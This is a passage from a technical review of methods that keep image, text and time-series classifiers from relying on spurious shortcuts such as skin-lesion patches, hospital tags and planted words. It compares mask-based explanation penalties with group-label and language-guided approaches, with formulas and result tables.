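Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each type of error is. In a population with the same mix of lesions as this collection, projected descent plus RRR would avoid about six false alarms for every additional cancer it missed, and RRR alone would avoid about three. Rieger and colleagues mention deciding whether to take a biopsy as a possible use of such a model. An unnecessary biopsy is usually much less serious than a missed cancer, so a clinic might well prefer the uncorrected network's errors.

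A clinic could also lower the threshold at which the corrected network reports cancer. A fair comparison would set the networks to detect the same share of cancers and then count each one's false alarms. Heo and colleagues report accuracy at only one threshold. AUC covers all thresholds, and Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP raised it by only 0.02 on unpatched photographs.

None of these figures measures the most dangerous error, which is that a network relying on the patch could classify a cancer as benign because there is a patch next to it. The collection has no images of cancers with patches, so it can't be used to test for this.

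To check whether some of their corrected networks still used the patch, Heo and colleagues painted over it in a colour resembling skin. Accuracy on patched harmless lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with projected descent, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds plus RRR. These averages are rough, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points between runs, and the paint itself may have affected the predictions a little. But the drop for projected descent is so large that the network almost certainly still relied on the patch. The comparison leaves out the uncorrected network, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

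### Results with R4 and Decoy DERM

Ghitu and colleagues report a much larger improvement on the same task. Worst-group accuracy was 51.7% without correction, 63.0% with RRR and 70.9% with interval bounds plus RRR. The sampled version of R4, which penalises the largest of several gradients measured near each example, reached 78.2%.

They don't report accuracy on cancers, but it can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The sampled version must therefore have detected at least 78% of cancers on average, about as many as Heo and colleagues' uncorrected network, and correctly classified at least 78% of unpatched harmless lesions. This is the best evidence that a correction can reduce false alarms without missing many more cancers. But this version was unreliable on the leaf photographs. The certified version, which did best there, reached 71.5% on skin lesions, with a standard deviation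 of 9 points.

Ghitu and colleagues also have an explanation for RRR's weak result. RRR made the network's gradients on the patch extremely small, but the gradients on the rest of the picture were almost as small. The network became insensitive to the lesion as well, and its average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%.

Decoy DERM is a medical dataset with a shortcut that researchers can control. It adds a coloured patch to a corner of each picture in DermMNIST, a collection of small colour pictures of skin lesions. The patch's colour matches the diagnosis in training but is unrelated to it at test time, so researchers can use Decoy DERM, unlike the original ISIC collection, to test what happens when a patch points to the wrong diagnosis.

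The uncorrected network was at chance, with 50.3% average accuracy on two classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.4% to 68.3% with RRR, 70.1% with interval bounds plus RRR, and 78.1% with certified R4. With certified R4, the range of possible gradients was about 300 times as wide on the rest of the image as on the patch. With RRR, the two ranges were almost equal, so it improved accuracy without constraining gradients much more tightly on the patch than on the lesion.

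### Dark corners, band-aids and rulers

Friedrich and colleagues tested six correction methods on ISIC 2019, a later collection, and removed the patched photographs from the test set. None of the methods raised overall accuracy, which was 88.4% without correction, 88.1% with RRR, 88.4% with RRR-G (which penalises Grad-CAM maps) and 80.3% with the influence-function method RBR. The methods could still have traded false alarms for missed cancers, as happened in the earlier collection, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

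Attribution on the patches fell. RRR halved the wrong-reason score under input gradients, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but only reduced the LIME score from 63.6% to 58.9%. RRR-G lowered the LIME score to 34.7%, which is more convincing because RRR-G doesn't train on LIME. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that all the methods reduced the scores, but in their figures counterexamples slightly raised the score under Grad-CAM, and CDEP raised it under LIME.

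The evidence is too weak to support their claim that the lower scores prove the corrections are useful even when accuracy stays the same. The networks may have relied less on the patches, but the test photographs had no patches, so a change in that reliance wouldn't have affected accuracy.

One Grad-CAM map from the RRR network highlighted the dark corners in some of the photographs. Friedrich and colleagues hadn't known about this possible shortcut, and they present its discovery as a benefit of looking at explanations after each correction. But the correction could equally have led the network to replace one shortcut with another. One map isn't enough to tell, and the team did not test how the corners affected predictions. They ran their remaining experiments only on the decoy datasets because ISIC 2019 seemed to contain further confounders.

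*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for removing several shortcuts one at a time. Software either groups pictures with similar attributions or shows which image parts most strongly activate a concept inside the network. A person checks the results for anything suspicious, such as band-aids. The software then trains a linear classifier on the network's activations to detect band-aids and traces the classifier's output back to the pixels to produce a mask for each picture. After correcting the network, the team repeats the process for the next artefact.

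For the correction, they changed the RRR penalty to

$$\frac{|\nabla_x f_p(x)|\cdot m}{\lVert\nabla_x f_p(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert m\rVert_2}$$

where $f_p$ is the raw score of the predicted class and $m$ is the mask. For a gradient of (1, 2) with the second feature marked, the penalty is $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$. Halving both gradients leaves it at 0.89, while a gradient of (3, 0) brings it to zero. A network therefore can't lower this penalty by becoming insensitive to everything, as the RRR network of Ghitu and colleagues did.

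The test was also more direct than in most medical experiments because Pahde and colleagues cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them onto others. For comparison, they created an artificial shortcut by adding the words "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma images used in training and to every test image. The table gives accuracy over eight diagnoses. A-ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the network's activations during further training.

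| Artefact | Network | Original test set, no correction (%) | Artefact added, no correction (%) | Artefact added, RRR (%) | Artefact added, A-ClArC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | VGG-16 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| Band-aid | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Band-aid | EfficientNet | 85.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Text | VGG-16 | 86.9 | 19.1 | 32.4 | 21.0 |
| Text | ResNet-18 | 89.5 | 35.6 | 75.7 | 45.3 |
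| Text | EfficientNet | 90.8 | 30.2 | 65.9 | 79.4 |

The planted text severely hurt performance, and RRR repaired much of the damage in two of the three networks. The real band-aids lowered performance by 5 to 9 points, and RRR recovered at most 3. Some of that loss may be unrecoverable because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion. Planted shortcuts can therefore make a correction look far more valuable than it is on shortcuts that occur in practice.

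Attribution was again a poor measure of how well the repair worked. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet's accuracy on pictures with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of attribution on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

Pahde and colleagues then corrected VGG-16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers one after another, keeping the earlier penalties in place. The share of attribution on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%, and accuracy on pictures with an added ruler rose from 68.7% to 71.8%. Correcting one artefact didn't noticeably increase the use of the other two, and they found no new shortcuts. But they retrained only the last layers, and they warn that new shortcuts might appear if more of the network were retrained.

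### Hospital markings and chest drains

X-rays often contain signs of where and how they were taken. Simpson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues showed that a network can identify the hospital from the image, and that this kind of confounding makes models generalise worse. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, recognising the hospital helps to predict pneumonia. Heo and colleagues give hospital tags as an example of such a cue. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported the same kind of problem in networks that detect COVID-19.

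Covering the tag removes only the most visible trace of the hospital. Simpson and colleagues also mention signal differences caused by its imaging settings, which no mask can isolate.

Chest drains, part of the treatment for a collapsed lung, are harder still to deal with. A network that relies on them can miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Masking the drain may also hide evidence of the collapse, because the drain lies partly over the chest. Even with the drain masked, a network could use other equipment in the image as a sign of treatment.

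An expert's outline of the diseased area makes it unnecessary to list all these cues, because everything outside the outline counts as irrelevant. GradMask uses outlines in this way and was developed partly because of hospital artefacts. Its original tests gave mixed results, but they used scans with no known shortcut. Simpson and colleagues tried training sets of 64 to 512 images and saw the first signs of improvement at 64 to 128. They suspect that shrinking the images erased some small tumours, which would have left the network with nothing to find inside the outline. On the pneumonia X-rays of Viviano and colleagues, which did have a known shortcut, performance with GradMask remained at chance.

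Pahde and colleagues corrected a less obvious radiology shortcut in 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to record which side it is. The images are scaled so that all hands look about the same size, which makes the letter look larger beside smaller hands. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter.

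Looking at individual concepts revealed this shortcut, while grouping similar attributions did not. Adding letters from other X-rays to the test pictures lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 78.6% to 62.2%, and RRR brought it back to 65.7%. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.6%, then rose to 68.9% with RRR and 74.4% with A-ClArC. RRR's penalty on pixels therefore recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of the lost accuracy in these two networks.

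### Separating the disease from the patient's sex

Some confounders in X-rays have no location. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that use a label for the confounder instead of a mask. In its chest X-ray task, the network had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the confounder was the patient's sex. Müller and Berens selected training images from CheXpert, a large public collection, so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

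Their network reduces each X-ray to four numbers. Two of them, $z_1$, predict the disease and the other two, $z_2$, predict the patient's sex. Most of the methods add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

$D$ measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. One choice is distance correlation, which is high if X-rays that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$, and zero only if the pairs are independent. Another is mutual information, estimated by a second network. An adversarial method instead trains the representation so that a classifier can't recover the patient's sex from it. The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which trains the network more often on the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis.

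The table gives AUC in percent on the original test set and on one where the link between sex and diagnosis is reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from $z_1$ (or from the single shared representation in the adversarial method). The ideal is 50%.

| Method | AUC, original | AUC, reversed | Sex identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79 | 46 | 85 |
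| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 69 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52 |

Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, but on these X-rays the combination added only one point of AUC, well within the spread between runs. The case for the combination is stronger on their eye scans, where the confounder was an artificial image defect they added. The AUC on the reversed test was 74 without correction, 90 with rebalancing and 98 with the combination. The combination also removed more information about sex from the disease numbers, which could matter if someone reused them for another task.

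The benchmark didn't include explanation penalties, so its results don't show how they compare with these methods. Rebalancing needs at least a few examples that break the pattern. The 5% that were exceptions in this experiment were enough, but the first ISIC collection has no images of cancers with patches to show the model more often.

### Tests at other hospitals

In these skin-lesion and X-ray experiments, the researchers tested corrected models on held-back parts of the same collections used for training. Some changed the test data by pasting in artefacts, painting over patches or altering the mix of patients. Such changes can show whether a model still depends on a known shortcut. None of the experiments tested a corrected model in clinical use or at a hospital that had supplied no training data, where the cameras, patients and routines may also differ.

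The gaze study by Kittisut and colleagues comes closest to an outside test, but its mixed results on X-rays from other sources don't show whether masking removed a shortcut. To find out whether a correction works outside its own dataset, a team would have to correct a known shortcut, such as the hospital tag, and compare the network before and after on X-rays from a hospital with different tags. The team would also have to count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

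## Comparison with methods that need no feature marks

People who know that a cue is irrelevant can use that knowledge by drawing a mask, labeling the examples that contain the cue, describing the task in a sentence, or picking the best of several finished models. Some methods need none of this during training. Each method fails when the information it relies on is missing, so when choosing a method, what a developer knows often matters more than benchmark scores.

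### Labelling examples instead of features

A group label records an example's class and whether the shortcut is present, such as "waterbird on land". Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to deep networks, uses these labels to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the overall average:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{n\in g}\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)$$

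Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to them. This adds less than 5% to training time.

The group DRO objective isn't enough on its own. With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training picture perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss was near zero in every group. On the celebrity faces, group DRO did no better on the worst group than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the team then raised weight decay to 10,000 times its default, which kept the networks from memorising the rare pictures. Ordinary training then fitted the rare groups poorly and scored 21.3% on the worst one, while group DRO scored 84.6%. Small groups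 overfit most, so the team also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which raised group DRO's score to 90.5%.

A simpler method uses the same labels to draw from each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. In a wider search over settings, this method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO.

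Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small set of examples. The developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and refits that layer on data in which every group is equally common. In the earlier two-feature logistic regression, the weights are (1, 2) and the second feature is the shortcut. If the features disagree, as in the input (1, −1), the score is 1 − 2 = −1, which has the wrong sign. On balanced data the second feature doesn't help predict the label, so refitting moves its weight to about zero and the score becomes positive.

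This works only if the frozen layers have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that they often have learned it. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The same replacement raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network whose training birds always had the matching background. That network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

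These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. To test the idea without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues made images from two stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and the core feature below. When the two halves always matched in training, the network got 0% accuracy on its worst group of mismatched images. Retraining the last layer raised this to high accuracy if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. If the frozen layers mix the background into the features that describe the bird, a linear layer may be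 unable to separate them.

### Learning from a first network's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do without group labels on the training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into a set $E$.
3. Train a second network in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

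$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{n\in E}\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\sum_{n\notin E}\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)$$

The first network learns the easy shortcut before it memorises the exceptions, so the exceptions are over-represented among its mistakes. If it trains for too long, it memorises them too and $E$ becomes uninformative. On Waterbirds, the published rates imply that $E$ held about 260 pictures, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. More than half were waterbirds on water, which follow the pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that these pictures were hard because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing them from $E$ lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method also corrects an imbalance between the classes.

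Related methods update the weights continually. Learning from Failure trains two networks together, one of which is designed to favour easy examples, and reached 78.0% on the same test. Another method minimises the average loss of the worst-fitted fraction of examples, which it recomputes throughout training, and reached 75.9%. Recomputing seems harmful, since Liu and colleagues' own method fell to 72.1% when they refreshed $E$ every 20 passes through the data.

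### A sentence instead of a mask

GALS (guiding visual attention with language specification), from Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaces the annotator with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". For every training picture, Grad-CAM computes which regions made CLIP match the picture to the phrase, and the result becomes a relevance map $A$ with values between 0 and 1. The classifier then trains with a version of RRR:

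$$\frac1N\sum_n\Big[-\log p_{nc_n}+\lambda\sum_d\Big|(1-A_{nd})\,\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big|\Big]$$

GALS still uses a mask, but nobody has to draw it. The user needs to know what the task is about, but not what the shortcut is. CLIP could often find the bird, even though it did poorly on the task itself, with a worst-group accuracy of 43.5%.

The phrase steers the classifier. Petryk and colleagues switched the task to naming the background, on pictures where bird and background always matched, and used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy on backgrounds rose from 72.9% to about 80%. The method fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region. It also can't handle shortcuts that share pixels with the core feature. The paper's example is estimating a person's age when race is the confounder.

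Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, use language without locating anything. In their explicit version, a frozen language model turns a description of each class into a vector. If $S_v$ holds the similarities between the image features of every pair of pictures in a batch of $N$, and $S_l$ the similarities between the descriptions of their classes, the extra loss is

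$$\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

The implicit version has no extra loss. It inserts a frozen block of a language model between the image encoder and the classifier, with small trainable layers on either side to match the dimensions.

Neither version specifies that the background is irrelevant. With two classes, the target $S_l$ contains only two values, 1 for pictures of the same class and one other number for pictures of different classes. If birds and backgrounds always match, a network that uses only the background can meet this target perfectly.

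The results are mixed. On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance. Accuracy for waterbirds on water also rose, from 77.0% to 83.5% and 86.8% respectively, so the gap between the two backgrounds did not shrink. For landbirds, the gap shrank by 4 to 5 points. The improvement was clearer on a skewed set of celebrity faces, where accuracy for non-blonde women rose from 27.7% to 47.7% and 53.8%. Repeating the experiment with meaningless descriptions, or with a frozen block of random weights, would show how much of the improvement comes from language.

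### Using the model's own attributions

Find-another-explanation, the procedure Ross and colleagues propose for cases without masks, trains a series of models that each rely on something different. The first model has no marks. On every training example, software then marks the features whose input gradients are at least $c$ times as large as the largest one, adds them to the earlier marks and trains the next model with RRR. If $g^{(k)}$ is the input gradient of model $k$, the next mask is

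$$m^{(k+1)}_{nd}=\max\Big(m^{(k)}_{nd},\;\mathbf 1\big[\,|g^{(k)}_{nd}|\ge c\,\max_j|g^{(k)}_{nj}|\,\big]\Big)$$

With $c=0.67$, this typically marks 2% to 5% of the features in each round. The rounds end when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, and an expert chooses among the models.

On Toy Color, the second model switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule without any human marks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained without swatches. But by the last round, the networks had started to use the swatches again in some cases. This is probably because the accumulated marks by then also covered much of the digit, so the penalty no longer favoured the digit over the swatch.

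Someone still has to recognise the good model. On Iris-Cancer, the later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy, so choosing by training accuracy would have picked the one that relied on the iris features. Ross and colleagues could compare test scores because they had test data without the shortcut. An expert without such data has to judge from the explanations, which is feasible for a grey swatch but hard for a subtler shortcut.

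Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also let attributions choose the regions, but they change the pictures instead of penalising gradients. For a picture of a goose, their method searches for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a similar class, such as a coot. It fills them with blurred or averaged content and trains on the altered picture $\tilde x$ with the original label:

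$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)$$

Training on counterexamples has the same form, except that a user chooses what to change. Without a user to choose, the method discourages reliance on any single cue, whether a watermark or the goose's neck. For one CLIP-based network, Chen and colleagues report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Those tests measure general robustness and have no known shortcut to remove.

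### When no training example breaks the correlation

Petryk and colleagues used two versions of Waterbirds, the standard one and one with no exceptions to the match between bird type and background. The table shows the number of training pictures in each group and the errors of a rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Standard: pictures | Standard: errors | No exceptions: pictures | No exceptions: errors |
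|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 | 3,694 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 184 | 0 | – |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 0 | – |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0 | 1,101 | 0 |
| Pictures whose background a mask can mark | 4,795 | | 4,795 | |

In the standard version, the background rule is wrong on 5% of the pictures overall but on 100% of those in two groups, so group DRO strongly discourages it. In the other version, the rule makes no errors in either of the groups that exist, so no choice of group weights can distinguish it from a rule that uses the bird. Just Train Twice has the same problem, because the first network can't make mistakes on pictures that are missing from the training set. An explanation penalty still distinguishes the two rules because it depends on gradients rather than errors, and it applies to all 4,795 pictures.

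The results fit this account. When the training data contained no exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 34.3% for an ordinary network, 34.8% when Petryk and colleagues reweighted the classes, and 56.7% with GALS. GALS improved accuracy considerably, but the result was still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Last-layer retraining can also help here if the developer finds a small balanced set elsewhere.

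Heo and colleagues cite medical imaging as a field where exceptions may be too rare for group methods. The first ISIC collection is an extreme case because it contains no images of cancers with a coloured patch.

### Shortcuts that nobody noticed or could mark

A mask carries no information about a cue that the annotator didn't mark. If the annotators of Waterbirds had marked only a watermark, an explanation penalty would not have discouraged the model from relying on the background. A method based on errors could still have found many of the 240 training images that break the background rule.

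Some known shortcuts, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, have no location in the image. A group method then needs only one label per image, which hospital records often contain. Rebalancing by sex and diagnosis worked this way in the experiment by Müller and Berens.

People can't define the right groups for a shortcut they haven't noticed. Sagawa and colleagues report experiments suggesting that group DRO tolerates imperfectly specified groups, but the groups must still be related to the shortcut. GALS has an advantage when the shortcut is in the background, because a phrase about the bird discourages attention to every cue outside the bird, including cues nobody has noticed.

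### Group labels in the validation data

Methods that need no group labels in training often still need them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity faces. The lower figures are close to what Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training with standard settings. The benefit therefore seems to depend almost entirely on the labelled validation set, and labelling it requires knowing the shortcut.

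The set can be small, since about 120 labelled pictures were enough on Waterbirds (86.9%), though half as many gave 76.0%. But the full validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A developer who has such data could also retrain the last layer directly on it.

GALS doesn't use group labels for tuning, but its Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so tuning for plain accuracy already favors models that ignore the background. Mask-based methods have often also been tuned on data that break the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label. In the harder Decoy MNIST of Heo and colleagues, for example, the validation pictures had decoys that matched the wrong digit. Ross and colleagues suggest balancing the size of the two loss terms in RRR, which is one of the few ways to choose a setting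 without such data.

### Direct comparisons

Heo and colleagues compared group DRO with the mask-based methods. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst digit was 28.1% with group DRO and 95.8% with the best mask-based method. On the leaf photographs, the figures were 58.0% and 80.1%. They call the comparison unfair to group DRO because masks provide richer supervision.

The comparison with group DRO is less fair than it seems, because the groups in both datasets were the classes, which every method already knows. Group DRO therefore received no information about the decoy or the background. The 28.1% may also be a copying error, since the paper lists the same average and worst-group accuracy, with the same spread, for RRR at one penalty strength.

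The skin-lesion test is more informative because its groups took the patch into account. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 55.9% for no correction and 67.5% for the best mask-based method. Its accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch was only 63.2%, while the mask-based methods stayed near 99%. This may be partly because it relied less on the patch, which at least one of the mask-based networks still used. But the 63.2% figure had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so it doesn't support a firm conclusion.

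Results on the standard version of Waterbirds are only roughly comparable across studies. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and each row should be compared with its own uncorrected network.

| Study | Method | Information used in training | No correction (%) | With method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal sampling of groups | group labels | 63.7 | 88.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Group DRO | group labels | 72.6 | 91.4 |
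| Liu and colleagues | Just Train Twice | none | 72.6 | 86.7 |
| Petryk and colleagues | GALS | a phrase about the task | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| Gowda and colleagues | Explicit guidance | class descriptions | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Gowda and colleagues | Implicit guidance | a frozen language block | 12.5 | 20.2 |

The uncorrected networks of Liu and Petryk have almost the same accuracy, so the difference between their results is probably meaningful. When there are exceptions, knowing which examples they are raises accuracy by about 19 points, and a rough automatic mask raises it by 3 or 4. The same kind of mask raised accuracy by 22 points when there were no exceptions.

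The 2026 comparison by Gowda and colleagues has a far weaker baseline and includes neither masks nor group labels, so it doesn't show how language guidance ranks against them. The 2025 Waterbirds result of Aniraj and colleagues isn't comparable because their network also used outlines of the birds at test time. A matched test would train the same network on the same Waterbirds pictures three times, once each with human masks, group labels and phrases, and tune all three versions on the same validation data.

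### Matching the method to what is known

Last-layer retraining is sensible to try first when the shortcut is known and at least a few dozen exceptions are labelled, because it takes only minutes even for large ImageNet networks. If the frozen layers don't contain the core feature, group DRO or equal sampling can retrain the whole network. Both also work for shortcuts that aren't tied to a location.

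Masks are most useful when the shortcut is visible and exceptions to it are missing or too rare to learn from. If the developer can name the relevant object but can't list the shortcuts around it, a vision-language model can use a phrase naming the object to produce rough masks for every picture, though someone should check a sample. Neither masks nor group labels help when a shortcut has no exceptions and no specific location in the picture, such as a scanner setting that always accompanies the disease. The developer then has to collect new data or alter that property artificially.

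When nobody knows what the shortcut is, find-another-explanation at least gives an expert different models to compare. Just Train Twice is harder to justify, because its good results depend on validation labels that nobody can assign until the shortcut is known. Its list of misclassified training examples may still help, since a person reading it might notice what the exceptions have in common and could then label groups or draw masks.

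## Text, time series and large pretrained models

Most experiments so far used pictures or tables, where a mask can mark a patch of pixels or a column. The approach needs changes for text and sensor recordings, and larger changes for pretrained models with billions of weights.

### Marking words

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which is possible for an embedding but not for a word such as "spielberg". A gradient penalty for text therefore acts on the embeddings of the marked words. However, a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word at all, and a real change, such as swapping one name for another, jumps from one embedding to another. RRR had the same problem with the yes/no asthma entry, and in text every feature is discrete.

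A word's relevance also depends on its context. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Sometimes "never" is the reason for the contradiction, as in "she never smokes" and "she smokes daily". A list of irrelevant words is easy to write, but one that included "never" would mark it as irrelevant even in pairs like this.

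In a transformer, each position takes in information from other positions from the first layer on. A penalty on the input embeddings still works, because the gradient follows every path from the marked word to the output. A penalty on the same position in a later layer would miss information that had already moved to other positions, as happened with late masking of bird photographs.

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) applies an explanation penalty to classifiers of toxic comments. Such classifiers often treat words like "gay" as signs of toxicity because many insults in the training data contain them. The method computes integrated gradients for each word and penalises their squared distance from a target, which is zero for identity terms. This reduced the bias without lowering performance on the original task. Liu and Avci also set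 positive targets for toxic words, which helped when training data were scarce. A zero target suits identity terms fairly well because a moderator would rarely want the term itself to decide the outcome, though the term can matter to the meaning of an actual insult.

### Decoy IMDB

Ghitu and colleagues built a text version of Decoy MNIST from 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, one of the two words appears at a random position, regardless of whether the review is positive or negative. The classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model, with a small network on top.

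| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Worst group, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RRR | 71.4 | 64.7 | 19.7 |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 74.0 | 68.6 | 25.3 |
| R4, sampled | 78.2 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8 | 83.0 | 12.3 |

The uncorrected scores are what you'd expect from a model that uses only the planted word, since it would be right on every review where the word matches the verdict and wrong on all the others. RRR helped a great deal on average but was unreliable. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy, so a standard deviation of almost 20 points around 64.7% means at least one run scored far lower.

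The formula may explain some of this. For text, Ghitu and colleagues penalise the gradient of the *loss*, which shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct. In the earlier logistic regression with weights (1, 2) and input (1, 1), the loss gradient on the marked feature is 0.095. Doubling both weights cuts it to 0.01, although the model relies more heavily on that feature. The planted words let BERT become confident on every training review, so the penalty could shrink while BERT still relied on those words.

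R4 avoids this by penalising the largest gradient found near each example. Words can't change gradually, so the adversarial version replaces each marked word in turn with whichever word on a list of irrelevant words gives the largest gradient. If a model uses the shortcut, replacing "spielberg" with "jonah" would make it confidently wrong. In the logistic example, flipping the marked feature to −1 raises the loss gradient from 0.095 to 1.46. The search therefore tends to find the examples that the training data lack.

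The test is easy in other respects, because the shortcut consists entirely of two fixed words and software can mark every occurrence. Ghitu and colleagues report no text results for the certified version of R4 or for interval bounds, the methods that did best on several of their image datasets.

### Shortcuts in the relation between words

Annotators can't identify some text shortcuts by marking individual words. For example, models trained on MNLI tend to predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". The shortcut is the overlap between the two sentences, and every word in them is relevant.

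UNMASK handles such cases by describing each shortcut as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any example. A language model proposes the patterns from unlabelled training examples, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was relying on the pattern.

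BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that remained after the tests, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't by itself show that a particular model needs correcting. For sentiment classification of film reviews, the check found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, and correcting for the correlated patterns anyway didn't help.

To correct the model, Ravuru and Srivastava use the patterns as group labels and retrain the last layer on balanced groups, without penalizing attributions. This raised accuracy on HANS, a test of the word-overlap shortcut, by up to 12.6 points. On toxic and harmless comments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with group labels assigned by people. For shortcuts like word overlap, labelling examples by rule seems to work better than marking words.

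### Time and frequency in sensor data

In a time series, a shortcut may sit at a particular moment, and a mask can mark those time steps. It may also be a faint hum that runs through the whole recording, and marking every time step would leave the model nothing to use. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, therefore let people mark frequencies as well. Their method, RioT, computes integrated gradients for each time step. It then applies a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies, to the attributions themselves. If $\hat e_k$ is the result at frequency $k$ and $m_k$ is the mask, the penalty for one series is essentially

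$$\sum_k m_k\,|\hat e_k|^2$$

The mask can also treat the real and imaginary parts of $\hat e_k$ separately.

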